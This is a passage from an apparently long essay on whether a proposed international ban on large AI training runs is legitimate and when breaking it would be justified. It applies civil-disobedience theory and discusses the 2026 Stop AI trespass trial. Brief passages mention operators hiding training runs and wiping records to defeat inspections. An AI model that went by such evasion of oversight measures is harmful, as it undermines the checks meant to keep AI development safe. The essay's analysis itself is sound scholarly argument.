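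Narrow powers, independent courts and an expiry date that only a legislative vote can extend would reduce the risk of abuse within democracies. These safeguards would do little to protect a Chinese researcher whose government used the ban as a pretext to question her.

### Lost benefits and the right to science

The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models and develop AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease or designing drugs, but they would lose whatever more capable general models could have done. This loss might be greatest in poor countries, where a reliable AI doctor or teacher could serve people who now have none. The council could also cap the world's production of AI chips, and any transfer of chipmaking equipment between members would need its unanimous approval. A country that wanted to start its own chip industry would therefore need permission from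 the two countries that lead the field.

Supporters can answer that poor countries have little control over AI now, and that most of their people would suffer in a catastrophe without having profited from AI. That is a good reason to give these countries seats on the council and a guaranteed share of permitted computing. Scher and colleagues mention pooled resources as a possible early step, but none of the draft's fifteen articles requires rich members to share anything.

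International human rights law protects some of what a ban would take away. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications", and requires states to respect the freedom indispensable for research. China has ratified the covenant, while the United States has signed but not ratified it. Governments may limit the right, but only by law and only to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society". The UN committee that oversees the covenant said in 2020 that governments should take precautions against unacceptable harm even without full scientific certainty.

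A temporary ban on large training runs could probably meet these conditions if the danger were serious and milder rules would not work. A permanent ban on broad areas of research would be much harder to defend, especially if scientists had no way to challenge it.

### How large does the risk have to be?

Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a ban. They cite the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. These estimates are opinions about something that has never happened, so they can't be tested against past cases.

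A simple calculation shows why the disagreement matters. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths and a ban delays it by 20 years, the delay leads to 0.1 × 62 million × 20 = 124 million deaths. If the ban also lowers the chance of extinction by p, it saves p × 8.2 billion lives on average, counting only people alive today. The two are equal when p is about 1.5 percentage points. At 10 percentage points, the ban saves far more lives than are lost to the delay, and at 0.5 it saves fewer.

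The assumptions about benefits and delay are invented, and other reasonable ones would move the threshold a long way. Counting future generations would favour the ban at much lower probabilities, while a ban that only drove development underground might not lower the risk at all. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to leaving such judgements to a small group of scholars whose values are unlike most people's. Their objection applies equally to a technical body that decides AI is too dangerous and to a company that decides it is safe enough.

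### Would the absence of a ban be more legitimate?

Without a ban, a few companies would decide how much risk everyone else runs, and almost none of those people have consented. American voters can elect a government that would regulate the companies, but Kenyans cannot. Buchanan and Keohane consider democracies' tendency to disregard the interests of foreigners a serious flaw. The companies also publish only part of what they know about their models, so outsiders cannot easily judge their decisions. Miotti points out that Sam Altman has called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and has also described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company.

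Opponents of a ban can answer that companies do not claim a right to rule. Companies give orders only to their own staff, and people do not normally need the world's permission to do research. Almost every useful activity, from driving to running a chemical plant, imposes some risk on strangers, and society would stop if every stranger could veto such activities. A ban would also impose risks on people who had not consented to them, including patients who die waiting for a treatment that a better model might have found.

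Societies usually tolerate such risks when they are small, when the people exposed to them also benefit, and when someone can compensate the victims. Driving roughly meets these conditions, and drivers still need licences and insurance. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would meet none of them, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate. If the chance is one in a million, AI development looks much more like driving, and the case for forbidding it worldwide is weak.

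## When would breaking the ban be justified?

Someone can accept that a ban has legitimate authority and still think she should break it in a particular case. Philosophers disagree about how strong her reasons must be, partly because they disagree about whether people have a duty to obey the law at all.

### Is there a duty to obey the law?

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that everyone has a natural duty to comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us", whether or not they have consented. The duty covers some bad laws, because even a fair legislature makes mistakes. Rawls thought citizens of a nearly just society should not treat its faults as a ready excuse for disobedience. On this view, an American engineer who considered the ban foolish would normally still have to obey it.

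In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons asked what it means for an institution to "apply" to someone. He imagined an institute in Montana that helps philosophers, treats them all justly, and then sends him a bill for membership dues. Its good work does not oblige him to pay. An engineer in a country outside the treaty could likewise argue that the good work of a council run by the United States and China does not oblige her to obey it. Simmons thought most people could make the same argument about their own governments, so they have no general duty to obey the law, though they often have other reasons to do what it requires.

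Michael Huemer argues in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) that governments have no special right to rule and may use force only where a private person could. One of his examples is a lifeboat that will sink unless the passengers bail out the water. If they refuse, someone with a gun may force them to bail, but he may not order a passenger to stop eating potato chips for their health. By this reasoning, a government could forcibly stop a training run that really threatened everyone, but it would struggle to justify punishing someone who had merely failed to register a few harmless computer chips.

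Simmons and Huemer are sceptical of a general duty to obey the law, but both accept ordinary duties not to harm other people, so their view does not free anyone to build a dangerous system. Their scepticism matters most where a ban prohibits conduct that endangers nobody.

### What can justify disobedience?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, Rawls thought people could justifiably break the law, publicly and without violence, to protest serious and long-standing injustice. They should appeal to principles that most citizens share, try lawful means first, and coordinate with other minorities that have similar grievances, so that not too many groups break the law at once. He was thinking mainly of injustices such as racial segregation, which violate equal basic liberties. His list of those liberties includes freedom of speech and thought but expressly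 leaves out a right to own the means of production. On his account, a ban on publishing research would therefore be a much better target for civil disobedience than a limit on owning chips.

Martin Luther King Jr. wrote in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" (1963) that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". He considered a law unjust if a majority imposed it on a minority without following it themselves, or if the minority had no vote on it. The MIRI draft does better on the first test than the second. The United States and China would accept the same training limits as everyone else, but most of the people bound by them would have no vote in either country. Besides persuading people, King wanted protests to create enough of a crisis that the authorities had to negotiate.

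Accepting the penalty shows that a protester is serious and respects the legal system as a whole. But it is harder to ask this of a researcher facing the 20-year maximum in the Sanders bill than of someone facing two weeks in jail. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected the requirement to accept punishment in "Taking Rights Seriously", a 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books. He argued that if people have a right to do something, the government is wrong to forbid it and wrong again to punish them for it, so they can hardly have a duty to accept the punishment.

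Joseph Raz argued in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that people in a liberal state have no general right to civil disobedience, because the law already protects their right to take part in politics. A particular act could still be justified if the cause was good enough. In an illiberal state, he thought, people may claim the political rights that their government denies them, even by breaking the law. A Chinese researcher could therefore have a right to organise an illegal demonstration against the ban. This would not give her a right to train a forbidden model, because training a model is not a way of taking part in politics.

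According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lefkowitz replies to Raz that legislatures have to end debates to make decisions, so the losing side may have lost only because it had too little time or money to persuade people. He thinks that side should be able to keep contesting the result through limited civil disobedience. This would protect an illegal march more readily than a training run, which mostly ignores the result rather than contesting it.

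In *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), Kimberley Brownlee defends a right to object on the basis of sincere conviction, and proposes two defences that courts should accept. The first, justification, means that the act was right, and would cover a reasonable and restrained response to a threat to people's basic needs. The second, excuse, means that the act may have been wrong but the person does not deserve full blame. Her *Expert Report for R. v. Breen* (2023) applies the second defence to non-violent climate activists, who are "willing to be seen and to bear the risks" of acting on their convictions. She thinks this defence fits open protesters better than people who quietly exempt themselves from a law.

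Candice Delmas would permit some secret disobedience too. In *A Duty to Resist*, Delmas (2018) argues that under unjust conditions, each of four common arguments for obeying the law can also require people to disobey it: those based on justice, fairness, the duty to rescue people in danger, and membership of a political community. She argues that they may sometimes act "uncivilly", by which she means covertly, evasively, offensively or even violently. Someone who hides a refugee from deportation, for instance, would defeat the purpose by announcing it.

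Delmas's argument depends on injustice, and a ban can be mistaken without being unjust. If a legislature honestly overestimates the danger of AI and restricts everyone equally, it has made an error, but people who profit less as a result are not in the position of refugees. Her argument would fit better if officials used the ban to persecute their critics or exempted their friends' companies. The duty to rescue also counts against disobedience when it would endanger others.

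### Does sincere disbelief excuse a dangerous act?

People who made illegal salt or sat at segregated lunch counters put hardly anyone but themselves at risk, but building a forbidden system could endanger everyone, if the ban's supporters are right. Rawls discusses a similar problem in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his book. He argues that someone who objects to a vague and harsh law against treason should not commit treason in protest, but could trespass or break a traffic law instead. Likewise, an opponent of the AI ban could block a road outside the regulator's office instead of training a forbidden system.

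An engineer who trains a forbidden model may sincerely believe it is safe. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks. The owner honestly believed it was sound, but Clifford held him responsible for the deaths because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. An engineer who stands to become rich from her model should likewise worry about whether the evidence justifies her confidence.

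A careful engineer might examine the evidence honestly and still be wrong. Her honesty would make her less blameworthy than the shipowner, and perhaps blameless, but it would give other people no reason to let her continue. If a driver sincerely but wrongly believes that his brakes work, a passer-by may still take his keys.

Even if the engineer strongly doubts that her training run would kill everyone, the risk may still be too high. If she puts the chance at one in a million, then with 8.2 billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,200 deaths. She would have to put the chance below one in 8.2 billion to bring that figure below one, and hardly anyone can justify such confidence about a new technology.

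The same arithmetic could justify forbidding almost anything if a critic only had to imagine a catastrophe. In 2008 two men asked a court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists had good reason to reject this, because cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying any planets. A developer who trains a model slightly above the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP can make a similar argument, since people have used comparable models for years, but a developer attempting a run far larger than any before has no such record.

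In his 1970 essay, Dworkin accepted that a government may override a right to prevent a catastrophe, but he insisted on the difference "between what may happen and what will happen". Following the judge Learned Hand, he wanted officials to discount the harm by its probability. He feared that no right would survive if speculation were enough to override it. This principle is an argument against a government that cites the risk of extinction to punish every minor breach of the ban, but it is a much weaker defense for someone whose own experiment carries a serious chance of disaster.

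*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, gives a further reason for caution. It describes imaginary scientists who have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air and must each decide whether to publish the details. If any one of them can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. Suppose 20 teams separately consider a project that is in fact too dangerous, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Bostrom and his co-authors conclude that people in this position should give some weight to the group's judgment, even when they are confident in their own.

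Deferring to the group is a poor rule if the group shares a mistake or if officials have silenced the people who disagree.

### What if the government is wrong?

The best argument in the engineer's defense begins with the possibility that the government is wrong about the danger. If AI is much safer than officials believe, patients may die because of the ban. Sincerity doesn't justify the ban any more than it justifies breaking it, and the confidence of the ban's supporters deserves as much scrutiny as the engineer's.

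The ban could also block evidence that would support lifting it. The MIRI draft would restrict some of the research needed to build the safety record that Scher and colleagues suggest as a condition for lifting the ban. Someone who broke the rules to show that a safety method worked could claim to be helping the government make a decision that its own rules had made impossible.

Unauthorised research sometimes proves experts wrong. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of bacteria to show that they could cause stomach inflammation, which most specialists doubted. He had not asked his hospital's ethics committee for permission. He fell ill, recovered, and later shared a Nobel Prize. But Marshall took the risk himself, while a developer testing whether a powerful system can escape human control cannot confine the danger to herself.

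Whether breaking the ban is justified also depends on what an experiment could show. A developer who trains a forbidden model without incident learns something about that model but much less about a more capable one, and if something does go wrong, the evidence may come too late to be useful. Experiments on existing models carry far less risk and could still show whether a method of control works. A researcher could also ask to run a larger experiment in a monitored facility. If officials refused every such request without giving reasons, her case for disobedience would become much stronger, because she could show that she had no lawful way to test the ban's assumptions.

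### Five ways of breaking the ban

None of these philosophers was writing about an AI ban, so the table below is an attempt to apply their principles to it. It assumes a reasonably just democracy.

| Act | Rawls | Raz | Brownlee | Delmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher openly publishes a forbidden paper | Possibly justified, as a last resort in defence of free speech | No general right, but the act might be justified | Good claim to an excuse | Justified if it resists a real injustice |
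| A company trains a model in secret | Not justified | Not justified | No excuse, since it hides | Almost certainly not justified |
| A hobbyist exceeds the chip limit | Not justified, since owning chips is not a basic liberty | No right | An excuse only if she acts openly and on principle | Justified only as resistance to injustice |
| An engineer refuses to help with surveillance | Usually justified as conscientious refusal | Usually justified | Justified or excused, especially if she is open about it | Justified, and possibly a duty |
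| A protester blocks an inspection | Possibly justified, if brief and a last resort | No general right, but the act might be justified | Good claim to an excuse | Justified if it resists a real injustice |

The secret training run is the easiest case to condemn. Marshall Cohen's essay *Civil Disobedience in a Constitutional Democracy* distinguishes civil disobedience from quiet evasion, such as secretly dodging the draft, by whether it is a protest, and a company that hides its data centre is not protesting. Delmas allows secrecy, but people who sheltered runaway slaves used it to protect someone from an injustice, while the company would be hiding its work from the people it might endanger. The company could argue that it hoped to cure diseases and would share the results, but it would still be deciding for everyone while preventing anyone from objecting.

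All four accounts favour the engineer who refuses to build surveillance software. She can usually resign without breaking any law. If the government ordered her to do the work, her refusal would add no danger, and someone else could probably replace her. Her actions would be harder to justify if she took the job and secretly sabotaged the software, because inspectors would then rely on a system that did not work. Her refusal would also be harder to justify if almost everyone with her skills refused, since a ban might fail without them. Even then, the government could offer better privacy safeguards before resorting to force.

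The accounts differ most over the researcher. Suppose she has found a method that halves the cost of training. She publishes it under her own name, explains why she thinks the rule is wrong, and waits for the police. This fully meets King's standard of openness. But nobody can withdraw the method once others have copied it, so her willingness to go to prison does not protect the people it might endanger. Rawls's treason example suggests that she should protest in some other way. Dworkin would ask whether the ban wrongly invades her right to free speech, or whether preventing a catastrophe justifies the restriction.

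Much therefore depends on what the paper contains. If it argues that the government has exaggerated the danger, and supports this with results from existing models, censoring it would be very hard to defend and publishing it easy to justify. If it gives step-by-step instructions for a cheaper training run, she could have made most of her political point without them.

Suppose a hobbyist keeps 20 H100s in a spare room when the limit is 16, because she wants to run larger models for her friends. Her chips would need about four years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so on their own they endanger nobody. Simmons and Huemer would see little wrong in what she does. Rawls would tell her to obey, since the limit takes away no basic liberty. She has no principled objection to the limit anyway, so she is an ordinary offender, though her offence is harmless.

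A hobbyist's offence looks less harmless if many people copy it. Ten thousand hobbyists with 20 chips each would have 200,000 between them. If they pooled these over the internet, they could complete the equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP run in about three months, even if the run needed six times as many operations as it would at a single site. The chip limit protects people only if nearly everyone keeps to it, so fairness gives the hobbyist a reason to comply, provided the danger is real and others are complying too.

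A protester who sits down in front of an inspector's car probably comes closest to the traditional idea of civil disobedience. She acts in public, hurts nobody and expects arrest. If the police remove her after half an hour, she has drawn attention to her cause while doing little harm. If she and her friends hold the gate for three days while the operator copies a model to a portable drive and wipes its records, they have helped to defeat the inspection. A protester therefore needs to know what her blockade is delaying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about non-violent action with Raz's example of a strike by ambulance workers, which may be legal and still do more harm than minor vandalism.

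### People who break the law to stop AI

The same standards apply to people who break the law because they think governments restrict AI too little. Stop AI, an activist group based near San Francisco, wants a permanent international ban and has blockaded AI companies' offices since 2024. Its members usually break laws they don't object to, such as those against trespass, to protest something else. Philosophers call this indirect civil disobedience, and most accept it, because protesters against some policies have no law they can break directly.

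On 22 February 2025, members of the group chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat in front of it. Police told them they could continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026). Prosecutors charged Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, with four misdemeanours.

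Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity. California accepts this defence only from someone who reasonably believed that there was an emergency and had no adequate legal alternative. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. A supporter quoted in NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta* said the jury rejected the defence. The jury convicted her on all four counts in June 2026. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment concerns.

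The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve about seven, and told her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could pay off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. When the group announced her sentence, she said its focus was shifting from company executives to city politicians. She went to jail on 14 August.

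A week later, another San Francisco judge sentenced seven people who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge in a protest over the war in Gaza (Kafton 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge protesters receive their sentence*). Each received 30 days, half of it in jail and the rest available as supervised work, plus more than $1,000 in fines and restitution. They remain free while they appeal. The judge, Teresa Caffese, said that civil disobedience has historically gone with accepting the legal consequences, according to Mesazhi's *Protestuesit propalestinezë dënohen me 30 ditë burg për bllokimin e urës*. It is unsurprising that their sentences were harsher than Kaufmyn's, since they had trapped drivers in traffic and the jury found them guilty of false imprisonment among other offences. Two cases with different charges can't show how courts treat anti-AI protest in general, but nothing in them suggests that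 Kaufmyn was punished unusually harshly because of her cause.

Kaufmyn meets most of the usual conditions for civil disobedience. She acted in public, stayed for the police and served her sentence. Her plea of not guilty does not count against her, since many philosophers think protesters may defend their actions in court. It is harder to say whether she had run out of lawful means. In early 2025 no prominent American politician was calling for a ban. By the end of 2026, bills were before two legislatures and large majorities in some polls favoured a pause, so another blockade would be harder to describe as a last resort.

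In the 1980s Dworkin argued that protests against stationing American nuclear missiles in Europe were very hard to justify, because they concerned a policy judgment about what would make people safer and did not defend anyone's rights. The philosopher Richard Norman responded in *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, and Robert Goodin replied that Dworkin had drawn the line between rights and policy arbitrarily. Stop AI's members could say that they are defending everyone's right not to be exposed to a deadly risk without consent. But if they object only that the government has misjudged a danger, Dworkin's argument would apply to them, and also to many people who would disobey a ban for the same reason.

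Someone who excuses Kaufmyn but condemns the researcher or the company needs a reason other than agreeing with her. One good reason is that a chained door endangers few people and a police officer can cut the chain, whereas a published training method cannot be taken back and might help someone do great harm. By the same standard, an opponent of the ban who chained the doors of the new AI regulator would deserve the same treatment as Kaufmyn. A campaigner who burned down a data centre to prevent extinction would endanger the people inside, and her sincerity would not excuse her, just as the company's confidence does not excuse its secret training run.

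Supporters of Stop AI could object that AI companies already legally expose everyone to an enormous risk. If the danger is as great as they believe, they are right that legality does not make it acceptable. This strengthens their complaint against the companies, but it does not show that a blockade reduces the risk. Blocking one door on a Saturday is unlikely to have delayed OpenAI's research by much.

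### How should a state treat principled offenders?

Dworkin thought governments should often be lenient towards people who disobey a doubtful law in good faith. His *On Not Prosecuting Civil Disobedience*, first published in 1968, concerned Americans who refused to serve in Vietnam because they thought the war immoral and the draft laws invalid. He argued that a society can tolerate some disobedience without collapsing, and that people who challenge a doubtful law in good faith can help the courts see what is wrong with it. He later wrote that governments have a "special responsibility" to soften the predicament of such people when this would not seriously damage other policies. Prosecutors can drop a case or choose a lesser charge, judges can pass a light sentence, and legislators can change the law.

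The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt set out the case for treating all lawbreakers alike. A trespasser with a noble cause has done the same thing as any other trespasser. If officials excuse the cases they consider justified, they will sometimes judge wrongly, and other people may conclude that they can break the law too. Judges might also be lenient only toward causes they like. A court sympathetic to AI safety could let off Kaufmyn and imprison the researcher, and an unsympathetic court could do the reverse.

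A court can avoid some of this favouritism by looking at how people acted and whom they endangered, without deciding whether their cause was right. Openness, restraint and a willingness to undo the damage would count in an offender's favour. The protester who briefly delays an inspection would deserve a small fine or a few days in jail, and the engineer who refuses surveillance work would usually deserve no punishment. The hobbyist might only have to give up her extra chips. A researcher who warned the authorities before publishing, and left out the most dangerous details, should receive a much lighter sentence than one who published everything and helped others use it.

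Dworkin's leniency has limits where the offence is dangerous, because he accepted that a government may restrict one person's rights to protect the rights of others. Those others must be entitled to protection as individuals, even if they are a small minority. People whom a training run might kill clearly have that entitlement, as do people who need protection from assault, but people who only want the law respected do not. So a court has good reason to be strict with someone who created a serious danger, and little reason to be strict with someone who broke a paperwork rule, even if the same statute covers both.

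Officials can also separate preventing harm from punishing it. They may have to seize a cluster within hours, whatever its owner believes, but once the danger has passed, they can consider the owner's motives and lose little by doing so. If Nagin is right that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, reliable inspections with moderate sentences would protect the public better than rare prosecutions with very long sentences.

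Governments can correct some of their mistakes later. In January 1977, President Jimmy Carter pardoned most of the men who had evaded the Vietnam draft, and several American states have cleared old convictions after legalising cannabis. An AI ban could similarly require a review of past convictions whenever the legislature raised the training limit or lifted a restriction on research.
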